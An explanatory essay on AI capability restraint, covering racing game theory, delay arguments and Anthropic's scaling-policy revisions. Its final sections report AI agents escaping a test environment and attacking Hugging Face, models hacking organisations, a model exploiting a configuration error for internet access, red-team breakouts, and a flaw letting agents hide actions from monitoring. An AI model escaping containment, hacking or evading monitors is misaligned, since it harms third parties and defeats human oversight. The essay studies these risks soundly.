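# Combining company, national and international restraint on AI development

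## What capability restraint is and why one level is not enough

Capability restraint means slowing, stopping or steering the development of more capable artificial intelligence (AI) so that safety work has more time. A company can practise it alone, a government can impose it on the companies under its law, and governments can agree on it with one another. These are different tasks because the tools that work on a company often don't work on a foreign state.

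People who want restraint fear that developers will build systems humans cannot control before anyone knows how to make them safe. Some opponents think this is unlikely. Others take the danger seriously but still object, because a slowdown delays the technology's benefits, can concentrate power in whoever enforces it, and can let authoritarian countries catch up or take the lead.

For years, capability restraint got little attention, even from people who worried about dangerous AI. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an early essay from AI Impacts, complained that these people dismissed the idea with hardly any thought. In 2026, however, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" AI development. Pacing means controlling when developers build AI above a given capability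 level, without necessarily halting them. A week after the letter, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals. *The Closing Window* (2026) raises the worry that governments may come to want restraint only after they have lost the ability to impose it.

"Restraint" also has a second meaning in this literature. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses it for a policy in which the United States would show its adversaries that it will not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A country could in principle do that while developing AI at full speed.

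### Restraint beside safety progress and risk evaluation

Joe Carlsmith (2025) writes in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* that safe development depends on safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. Carlsmith is a philosopher at Anthropic, one of the leading developers, but he is not writing on its behalf.

In his model, a developer's capability frontier and safety range lie on a single scale of AI capability. The frontier is the most powerful system the developer has built or deployed. The safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build and deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier within the safety range.

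Safety progress widens the range, for instance through better ways of shaping an AI system's motives or limiting the damage it could do if it went wrong. Risk evaluation means finding out where the frontier and the limit of the range are, and where the next step in development would put them. It includes tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasts, and safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a given step is acceptably safe. Capability restraint holds the frontier back while the range catches up.

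Carlsmith compares AI development to an expedition into a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, which represents safety progress, and a weak flashlight for finding it, which represents risk evaluation. Restraint is their ability to stand still until the lamp has melted the slime. Restraint doesn't remove any danger by itself, because explorers who stand still without using the lamp gain only time.

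Carlsmith admits that the model is crude, since capability has many dimensions and "safe" is a matter of probability with no sharp threshold. A larger gap is that the model describes only one developer. In reality, each developer has its own frontier and its own range, and a careful, well-informed developer gets little protection from its own care if a rival is neither careful nor well informed. Each may also take more risk for fear that the other will gain power or market share.

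### How frontier AI is made, and by whom

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI models of its time. Its main physical input is compute, the chips and computing time it uses to train, test and run models. The chips come through a narrow supply chain, which gives governments a point of control. Carlsmith, in a later essay on restraint, names two of the few firms the chain depends on: ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of the chips. Nvidia's revenue shows the scale of demand. The company, the leading chip designer, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news roundup.

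Algorithms, the methods developers use to turn compute into a capable model, are the other main input. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. A fixed cap on compute therefore holds developers back less each year. Algorithms are also much harder for outsiders to see than data centres.

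In training, the developer runs large amounts of text and other data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Further rounds reward the model for completing tasks, such as writing code that works. Inference means running the finished model. A company has to divide its compute between uses, which AI Futures Project sorts into inference for paying customers, safety research, and research and development towards more capable models.

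Developers also use their own models internally to write code and help with experiments for their successors. Better models can therefore speed up the development of still better ones, even if none is released to the public. For this reason, AI Futures Project wants a pause to cover internal models as well.

Keeping a product from the public is different from capability restraint, because it may prevent misuse but does not slow the development of the next model. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber, a model that had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

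The American companies Anthropic, Google and OpenAI lead the field. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that all three released new flagships within ten days: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. Fable 5.2 passed Carbon to take first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard. OpenAI then claimed a 5.5-point win over Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, though FORSMILE notes that OpenAI chose the conditions of the comparison. Meta is the fourth large American developer, and Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major models from the four companies in 2026 up to 18 November, 12 of them in the last six weeks. The commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, sees the race as one between Anthropic and OpenAI alone, and puts their compute commitments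 at $895 billion and $750 billion respectively. In China, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, and Baidu published the weights of a new low-cost model, so others can run it themselves.

A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival, measured in months of progress at full speed. Release dates are only a rough guide to it, since companies hold unreleased models. The lead looks very short among the top American companies but is longer between countries. AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is about four to eight months ahead of China. Followers can shorten a lead by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is far cheaper than making the same progress independently. The group thinks much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

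### Individual and collective restraint

Carlsmith classifies restraint by whether it involves other actors. In individual restraint, one actor holds back without requiring others to do the same, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they paused parts of their training in 2026. Individual restraint takes two forms.

He calls the first "burning a lead." An actor that is ahead uses its lead to work more slowly and safely, and stops doing so before a rival overtakes it. The actor has only as much time as its lead provides, and the lead may be small if everyone is racing, perhaps to gain a lead that they can burn.

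The other form is dropping out of the race, which means slowing or stopping even if that means falling behind. Carlsmith lists several motives. An actor may think that continuing is too risky, or refuse to be the one who destroys humanity even if someone else will do it anyway. It may hope to ease the pressure on the others a little. Or it may want to follow the policy it wishes everyone in its position would follow, even if it doesn't expect them to. An actor that drops out can still do safety research and publish it, and would have more resources for that than before. But the remaining racers are as dangerous as they were. Anthropic has conceded much of this about itself. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, it wrote that a pause by one company alone "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing.

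Individual restraint still has advantages. A single cautious actor can begin immediately, without a treaty or statute. Individual restraint also concentrates less power over AI, because nobody has to police anybody else.

Collective restraint is restraint by several actors that results from an agreement, a rule or pressure. Carlsmith's examples include mutual commitments that the parties can check, enforcement by governments, limits on the compute or money available to a developer, and social pressure such as boycotts and withdrawn investment. These kinds can overlap. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, asks developers to pause certain work whenever a model fails a set of safety tests. Other developers then pause related work once they learn of it. In one version, only public pressure holds developers to this. In another, they agree to it beforehand, and in a third, they submit to a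 single auditor who tests all their models.

Whether restraint is individual or collective depends on which actors one considers. A law that slows every American company is collective restraint among those companies but individual restraint by the United States relative to China. Like a company acting alone, the United States can hold back only while it has a lead. After that, it must either end its restraint or drop out of the competition.

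### Stopping development and approving its next step

To stop development, an authority needs a limit that developers may not cross and a way to detect violations. Approving the next step, which Carlsmith calls "green-lighting", requires a safety standard, evidence that it has been met, and a judge whom the parties trust with that evidence. Within a country, a regulator can be that judge, as aviation authorities are for new aircraft.

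Some advocates would stop all AI development first and work out the rest later. Carlsmith grants that this is simpler and could be worthwhile if further progress were dangerous enough. But he doubts that a stop can last for decades, because many actors might build AI unsafely, political leaders change, and research on algorithms is hard to detect. If the stop is temporary, someone has to use the time for safety research on actual AI systems, and the regime has to permit that research. He also suspects that governments are less likely to adopt a scheme that offers no way forward.

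A long stop also creates an overhang, which is the unused compute or ideas that build up during a slowdown and allow a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends. Chips keep accumulating while nobody may train on them, and if the agreement collapses, every party can use all of its chips at once.

Carlsmith therefore prefers a series of checkpoints to one long pause. At each new level of capability, a developer could proceed once its safety case met the standard for that level. He would also let the standard change, since it might make sense to accept more risk if unapproved projects were catching up. Critics of restraint and some of its supporters will see this as a loophole, but under a fixed standard the least careful developer could take the lead.

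Restraint can also steer development toward some kinds of AI and away from others. A regime might hold back general, autonomous agents but allow narrow or less autonomous systems, in the hope of keeping many of the benefits. Carlsmith thinks the trade-offs of this approach will be harsher than its proponents expect.

### Who can give orders to whom

A company's management can order staff to halt a training run without anyone else's consent. A government can give orders to the companies under its law and punish those that disobey. At the state level, for example, New York's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, an AI safety law that takes effect in January 2027, FORSMILE reports. Companies have no such authority over each other, so an agreement among them depends on goodwill or outside pressure unless a government enforces it.

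Carlsmith points out that no international body has the authority over states that a national government has at home, and he is unsure that anyone should want one. A body with a worldwide monopoly on force might lower the risk from AI, but it might also be a grave danger itself. The existing international instruments are weaker: treaties such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectorates such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, export controls, mutual deterrence, and talks like those the United States and China agreed to hold in 2026.

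The lack of a common authority also affects verification, which means checking that another party is keeping to a limit. A government can require a company to admit an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with lasting, employee-like access to its internal systems. AI Futures Project thinks these evaluators, backed by state penalties, should be enough for domestic rules. Verification is harder between states because the inspected state may have an intelligence service and control its own data centres. The group expects international inspectors to need more robust tools built into the hardware.

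Carlsmith writes that domestic regulation may make companies within one country slow down, but that the race between countries requires some other mechanism. Any combined design therefore has to start from this difference. He is more optimistic about the domestic half, though still fairly pessimistic about it in absolute terms.

National rules and international agreements cannot replace each other. A national rule means companies need not fear being overtaken by domestic competitors, but a foreign rival can still overtake the country, and pressure to relax the rule will grow as that rival closes in. An agreement between states could relieve that pressure, but it halts training runs only once each government orders its own companies or state projects to comply and their leaders pass those orders on to the engineers.

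## Working out what kind of race the actors are in

Anyone who wants companies or countries to slow down first has to find out why they don't. Some may want to slow down but expect their rivals to race on. Others would race even if every rival stopped, or see no danger worth slowing down for. These problems call for different tools but look the same from outside, because in each case everyone is rushing. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks going fast may not serve even a selfish developer, but admits that this is hard to get across when developers say they are racing and act accordingly. Asking what each developer would do if it knew its rivals had stopped reveals more than observing how it acts now.

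### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Rational players therefore both defect unless something outside the game changes the payoffs.

Grace's earlier essay for AI Impacts gives a conventional arms race as an example. Building weapons costs one unit, and a side with more weapons than the other takes everything the other owns, worth ten units. A side that builds gains nine units if its rival is unarmed, and loses one unit instead of ten if its rival is armed. Both sides therefore build, and each ends up one unit poorer than if neither had.

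In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing, so each wants to hunt it only if the other will. The game therefore has two equilibria (outcomes in which neither player gains by changing its choice alone), one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt hares. Cooperation doesn't depend on removing a temptation to cheat, because a player who is confident that the other will hunt the stag wants to hunt it too.

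Grace turns her arms race into a stag hunt by adding a 50% chance that building destroys everything. Building alone is now worth −1 on average, against 0 if neither side builds. If the other side is building, though, joining in is worth −6 on average and holding back is worth −10. With her other figures unchanged, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of destruction is below 45%. Above 90%, neither side should build, whatever the other does. She made the payoffs up, so these cut-offs aren't estimates for real AI, but they show how the same race can be either game depending on how dangerous it is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes public debate for mostly assuming the prisoner's dilemma.

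### A worked example

Carlsmith imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Each country expects that building it alone would bring a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance of a world order led by itself. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the eventual risk of extinction falls to 10%, and the resulting world order is between the other two in value.

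Carlsmith doesn't put numbers on these orders, and the kind of game depends on those numbers. The values here are illustrative, not estimates. Extinction counts as 0, a country's own order as 1, the rival's order as *u* and a shared order as *m*. The example assumes that the situation looks the same from either side, and that each side has even odds of being first if both rush. The table gives each outcome's expected value for one side, which is the probability-weighted average of what might happen. The last column adds a penalty for rushing, which the next part explains.

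| This side | Rival | Expected value | *u* = 0, *m* = 0.75 | *u* = 0, *m* = 0.5 | *u* = 0, *m* = 0.5, penalty of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 0.9*m* | 0.675 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Rushes | Restrains | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Restrains | Rushes | 0.4*u* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rushes | Rushes | 0.25 + 0.2*u* | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

If the rival rushes, rushing is worth 0.25 + 0.2*u* and restraint is worth 0.4*u*. Rushing is therefore better whenever *u* is below 1.25, which covers everyone who likes their own order at least as much as the rival's. If the rival holds back, restraint is better only if 0.9*m* exceeds 0.5, so *m* must be above about 0.56.

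The two countries are in a stag hunt if *m* is above that value. If *m* is below it, they are in a prisoner's dilemma as long as they still prefer mutual restraint to mutual rushing, which holds from about 0.28 to 0.56 when *u* is 0. If *m* is lower still, both prefer mutual rushing, so neither would gain from an agreement to hold back.

Which game the countries are in therefore depends largely on how bad it would be to lose. If the shared order is worth exactly halfway between the other two, *m* passes 0.56 once *u* exceeds about 0.11. In that case, a country that sees even modest value in its rival's victory is in a stag hunt, while one that thinks the rival's order as bad as extinction is in a prisoner's dilemma. Grace doubts that foreign values would turn out much worse than local ones if the winner had made its AI safe. She reports that her friends reply that the rival might permanently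 fix some poorly considered version of its values in place. Carlsmith also thinks the danger of permanent authoritarianism is too serious to dismiss. Neither gives a figure for *u*, and people who agree entirely about extinction could still disagree about which game this is.

Even the case for rushing when a rival rushes is weaker than the table suggests. Carlsmith points out that a second racer can add danger, since its safety efforts may fail even if the first racer's succeed. In the table, the average extinction risk when both rush is 55%. If *u* were 0.8 and the second racer raised that risk above about 65%, a country would do better to hold back even while its rival rushed.

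The AI Impacts essay reaches a similar result differently, using a spreadsheet model in which safety research also helps the rival. In the model, the rival puts everything into speed, AI that doesn't share human aims has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and committing fully to safety reduces a player's chance of coming first from 50% to zero. The player should still commit fully to safety, because half the benefit of its work reaches the rival. The player is better off losing to a rival with that much safety than winning with almost none. Grace calls her models flawed, and this result depends on the rival using the research. But it undermines the assumption that a country must race merely because its rival does.

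### Adding a regulator

Suppose two companies have *u* at 0 and *m* at 0.5, and their government penalises either one for rushing. The expected penalty is its size multiplied by the chance that the regulator catches the violation. Once the expected penalty exceeds 0.05, rushing against a restrained rival is worth less than the 0.45 from mutual restraint, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Once it exceeds 0.25, restraint is the better choice whatever the other company does, as the last column of the table shows for an expected penalty of 0.3.

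That is a very heavy penalty, equal to a quarter of what the company thinks winning the whole race is worth. If the regulator catches only half of all violations, the penalty has to be twice as large. An order to stop a training run might be a penalty of this size, whether or not fines in current law come close.

The penalty also has to be larger if the government can collect it only after the race, because it can't collect anything if everyone has died. When both companies rush, they survive 45% of the time, so a penalty they always pay if they survive would have to exceed about 0.56 to have the same effect. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue more generally that the law can hold a company liable only for non-catastrophic accidents. If AI advances in sudden leaps, they expect safeguards that apply beforehand to work better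 than liability afterwards.

No authority can penalise the United States or China in this way. A rival state can threaten sanctions or sabotage, but it is also in the race, and its target can retaliate.

### How much trust each side needs

Askell and her co-authors, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, treat trust as a probability. Let *p* be one company's estimate of the chance that the other will cooperate. Write *a* for the value of mutual cooperation, *b* for cooperating while the other defects, *c* for defecting while the other cooperates, and *d* for mutual defection. The company should cooperate if

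*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

In the stag hunt with *u* at 0 and *m* at 0.75, a player should hold back only if it is more than about 59% confident that its rival will too. In the prisoner's dilemma with *m* at 0.5, no amount of confidence is enough without a penalty. With an expected penalty of 0.1, the required confidence is 75%. It falls to 50% with a penalty of 0.15 and 25% with a penalty of 0.2. So a regulator too weak to force restraint on its own can still help companies hold back if they partly trust each other.

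Askell and colleagues derive five policy aims from this inequality: to raise trust, increase the gains from mutual cooperation, reduce the loss to a cooperator whom the other side betrays, reduce the gain from betrayal, and increase the loss from mutual defection. Fines serve the last two. They think cooperation is harder when the leading companies are close together, because a company then gains more by cutting corners while its rivals are careful.

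They also observe that every change to the payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse is not true. A regulator that doesn't know which game its companies are playing can therefore assume a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is wrong, the result is some unnecessary enforcement. The same assumption is riskier between states, because they have no enforcer and may give up on an agreement that would have held.

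### Disbelief, mistakes and additional players

Suppose that a company, unlike the actors considered so far, puts all the risks at zero. With *u* at 0 and *m* at 0.5, it values rushing alone at 1 and mutual rushing at 0.5. Mutual restraint is also worth 0.5, so the company gains nothing from an agreement, and if delay has any downside, the agreement leaves it worse off. Carlsmith considers this worse than either game, since such an actor will rush whatever it expects others to do and doesn't even want everyone to slow down. The penalty needed to stop it is 0.5, twice the earlier figure. A government can impose that penalty without changing the company's mind, but the options for dealing with a foreign state that doesn't believe in the risk are persuasion and coercion.

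One actor's disbelief also changes what the others should do. Askell and colleagues note that a cautious company has less reason to cooperate if it thinks a less cautious one will exploit it. If the cautious company then cuts back on safety, the other has grounds to distrust it. Some forgiveness can stop a single misunderstanding from starting this cycle. But companies may neglect safety without meaning to, and they can dispute whether anyone has broken a vague agreement.

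Beliefs about the rival can also be wrong in the other direction. Grace suspects people expect an enemy to keep believing falsehoods because those falsehoods would help it race. But if AI really is likely to kill everyone, the enemy has a strong reason to find that out.

More players make restraint harder if a single defector can ruin it. A player who is 90% confident that each of six independent rivals will hold back can be only 53% confident that all of them will, which is below the 59% it needed in the two-player stag hunt. This comparison is rough, because the payoffs would change too. Grace writes in TIME that the real game depends partly on how much the danger rises when additional parties speed up. If most of the danger comes from the leaders, a small defector matters less.

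Askell and colleagues say that repeated interaction makes cooperation easier, because actors who will meet again can reward cooperation and punish betrayal. They add that very rapid AI progress would leave fewer chances to do this, because the first betrayal might settle the outcome.

Expectations of defection can also be self-fulfilling. In a stag hunt, a country that announces that its rival will certainly race, and races for that reason, gives the rival a good reason to race too. Carlsmith therefore wants countries to signal that they would play their part in mutual restraint. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how politicians and companies use fear of a rival to argue against safety rules. In 2025, for example, supporters of a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation by US states, which Congress did not enact, warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. Abiri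 documents the argument and its influence, but we cannot infer from this whether China would have slowed down if Americans had talked differently.

The value of a cooperative signal also depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, an actor that slows down first gets the loser's payoff. Even in a stag hunt, if the opponent is known to be racing, Grace recommends talking to them as well as holding back.

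### Whether delay is worth having

Two sides could have every assurance they need and still disagree about how long to wait before building superintelligence. If safe superintelligence would cure diseases and reduce other threats to humanity, waiting longer leaves people exposed to them for longer.

Carlsmith estimates how much a year's delay would have to reduce the risk from uncontrolled AI to be worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, or 60 million out of 8 billion. He puts the risk of a catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples civilisation, from causes other than AI, at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from uncontrolled AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The low end applies to someone concerned with humanity's long-run survival, and the high end to someone concerned with the people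 now alive. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily reduce the risk by this much each year for some years, though maybe not for decades.

His figures also weaken the case for waiting when the risk is 1% or less, as some advocates of restraint would. Delay could then reduce the risk by at most one percentage point, which would justify waiting ten years at the low end of his range, but little more than one year at a death rate of 0.75%.

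In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom is less patient. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He calculates that they could expect to live about 1,400 years if superintelligence kept them as healthy as 20-year-olds. Launching it now rather than never would then raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of everyone dying was below 97%. This result depends on his assumptions and concerns only averages, so it doesn't follow that people should accept such a risk.

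In Bostrom's models, when waiting makes AI safer, the best delay is usually less than ten years, and often zero if the initial risk is low. Longer delays are best mainly when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. The best delay is short if safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low enough to proceed, or very slow, because waiting reduces the risk too little. It tends to be longer for people who value future years less than present ones or who are averse to gambling with their lives. The prospect of a much better life after AI arrives shortens it.

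Bostrom also thinks the timing of a delay matters. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines loosely, because researchers can then study the real system. He therefore often favours pausing for months or a few years at that point, and in some scenarios he would speed up development until then. This is an argument against slowing down now. But such a pause would still require someone who can stop every leading developer at the right moment, and in his calculations he assumes that one decision-maker controls the date.

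Part of Bostrom's disagreement with Carlsmith concerns the death rate. Bostrom uses 2.5% a year, the constant rate that would give people 40 more years on average. Carlsmith thinks this is much too high, and for a delay of a few years his 0.75% is closer to the share of people who would actually die each year. In a simple version of Bostrom's model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly fall in AI risk exceeds the death rate multiplied by the chance of a safe launch. If the AI risk is 50%, the risk must fall by more than about 0.4 percentage points a year on Carlsmith's rate, or 1.25 on Bostrom's. The choice of rate matters less than it seems to, because productive safety research could lower the risk fast enough to meet either threshold, while research that is making no progress would not meet even the lower one.

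The larger difference is over whose interests count. In the preface to a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he left out the analysis from the standpoint of minimising existential risk, and that an overall verdict would have to consider other factors. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads him as mostly in favour of rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Even with future generations included, some gambles may be justified. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the interests of humanity as a whole and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational. Under the same model, actors who value only their own survival should accept more risk.

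Bostrom warns that an international pause could create a prisoner's dilemma in which some parties cheat through covert programmes. The loss from waiting, which the earlier value of 0.9*m* for mutual restraint left out, makes that more likely. For a government that puts this loss at Bostrom's 2.5% a year, the threshold for a stag hunt rises from 0.56 to about 0.63 with a five-year slowdown and about 0.71 with a ten-year one. At Carlsmith's 0.1%, the threshold hardly changes. Two governments that agree about the danger but care mainly about their living citizens are therefore more likely to need enforcement, especially if they want a long slowdown.

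## When one company slows down alone

A company that slows down alone cannot control what its rivals do in the meantime. Its options range from keeping one product off the market to ending its AI development. They differ in how much the company gives up and in how much they reduce the total risk from all developers.

### What a company can hold back

Holding back a release costs the company sales but keeps a dangerous model away from criminals and careless customers. The model can still cause harm from inside the company, though. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a closed test environment at OpenAI. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI describes as internal-only.

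A company can also restrict what its own researchers do with a new model. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that after training any model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. This slows research less than a two-week halt would, since researchers still have the previous model. But it does limit AI's help with research, which is an important source of speed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). For a company that trains a frontier model every three months, 14 days is about a sixth of the time between models.

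Pausing training delays the next model itself. Amodei writes, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause uses up almost half of a three-month lead over the nearest American rival, and between about an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months over China. A company in second place falls further behind with every week it pauses. In either case, total risk falls only if the company uses the time for safety work that it would otherwise have skipped or rushed.

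A company that drops out loses its place at the frontier and probably much of its revenue. The effect on total risk depends on how the danger arises. Suppose, for illustration, that three developers are racing. The most careful has a 5% chance of building something that causes a catastrophe, and the other two have a 15% chance each, independently of one another. If any of the three can cause the catastrophe, total risk is about 31%, and it falls to about 28% when the careful developer leaves. If only the first to build superintelligence can cause it, and each is equally likely to be first, total risk is about 12%, and it rises to 15% when the careful developer leaves.

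Safety research can reverse either result. In the first case, leaving does harm if it raises each rival's risk from 15% to more than about 17%, perhaps because the rivals had been copying the careful developer's safeguards. In the second, leaving helps if the research the developer then publishes cuts each rival's risk to below about 12%. Carlsmith points out that dropping out frees resources for such research, but Anthropic expects responsible developers that fall behind to lose the ability to do it. Both may be right if a company that drops out can spend a larger share of its effort on safety but no longer has frontier models to study or the income to pay for the work.

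A company that stopped might also change other people's minds. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, think a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal that the risks are serious, and could have prompted wider action. Karnofsky (2026), who led the latest rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, doubts this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expects a long period in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but also can't prove that they are dangerous, and a company that stopped then would seem to be raising a false alarm. He also expects that some companies not far behind would see the pause as an opportunity. He accepts that stopping alone to warn others might one day be the best option, but he doesn't want a company to commit to that in advance.

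### Promising in advance to stop

A company that waits until a dangerous model is nearly ready before deciding whether to stop will be under heavy pressure to carry on. With a conditional, or if-then, commitment, the company decides in advance that if a model reaches a given capability, it won't go further until it has matching safeguards. Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on this idea in September 2023. For example, once a model might help people with modest expertise to make biological weapons, Anthropic had to add filters against such requests and better protection against theft of the model's weights. If it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time, it was to pause. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

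The first version of the promise let Anthropic loosen its limits only in an extreme emergency. The second, in 2024, let it do so if a rival without equivalent safeguards had reached, or was about to reach, one of the same thresholds.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but some stricter future safeguards, including security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing model weights, became recommendations for the whole industry. The company also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of non-binding safety goals.

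Anthropic's main argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was that if one developer paused and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic had other reasons for the change that don't depend on reckless rivals. Anthropic (2026) explains that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but an extensive laboratory trial hadn't settled whether it was high. One company might also be unable to implement the safeguards for later thresholds on its own. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judges the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

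Karnofsky adds that the old policy put pressure on the company's judgement. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause, potentially for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. Any if-then commitment has this weakness if the company that would have to stop also judges whether it must. A harsher consequence makes the promise stronger on paper, but it also gives the company more reason to avoid finding that a threshold has been crossed.

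Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the temptation to cut corners is strongest.

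"Highly capable" is also a high bar, meaning roughly a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. For AI research, Anthropic's working test in version 3.0 is whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. METR found that AI help has nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, which is close to that threshold, although the two measures may start from different baselines. Anthropic can also rewrite the test. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

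Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees the change as the end of an experiment in voluntary self-government. He also remarks that Anthropic should stop scaling up its models and campaign for a general pause, but not because its own policy forces it to, which would make it look as if it had sabotaged itself and wanted to hold others back. The post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who says he always considered the policy empty. A LessWrong commenter similarly argues that, under the old version, the most important condition was whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea.

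Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, also reacted badly at first. They thought Anthropic was now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a pledge would have brought more public scrutiny than admitting a high risk in a report. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new reporting. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they came to think that openness about this was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still think it could have committed to less demanding steps, such as getting board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level.

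### The pauses of 2026

Karnofsky wrote in February that he didn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of this kind of policy. Within six months, OpenAI had paused some of its training, partly because of such a policy.

The Hugging Face attack was one trigger for OpenAI's slowdown. Another, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its own if-then framework. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then let work resume case by case. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest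 models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*, while smaller runs continued. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring alone needed extra compute equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored work used.

According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic disclosed an incident of its own on 30 July, after it reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations. A month later, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

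OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. This pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences. Some broke out and reached the live internet, and the company fixed the flaws they had used.

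Outsiders couldn't fully check the repairs. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI did not announce that training had resumed until 23 October, three weeks after it restarted.

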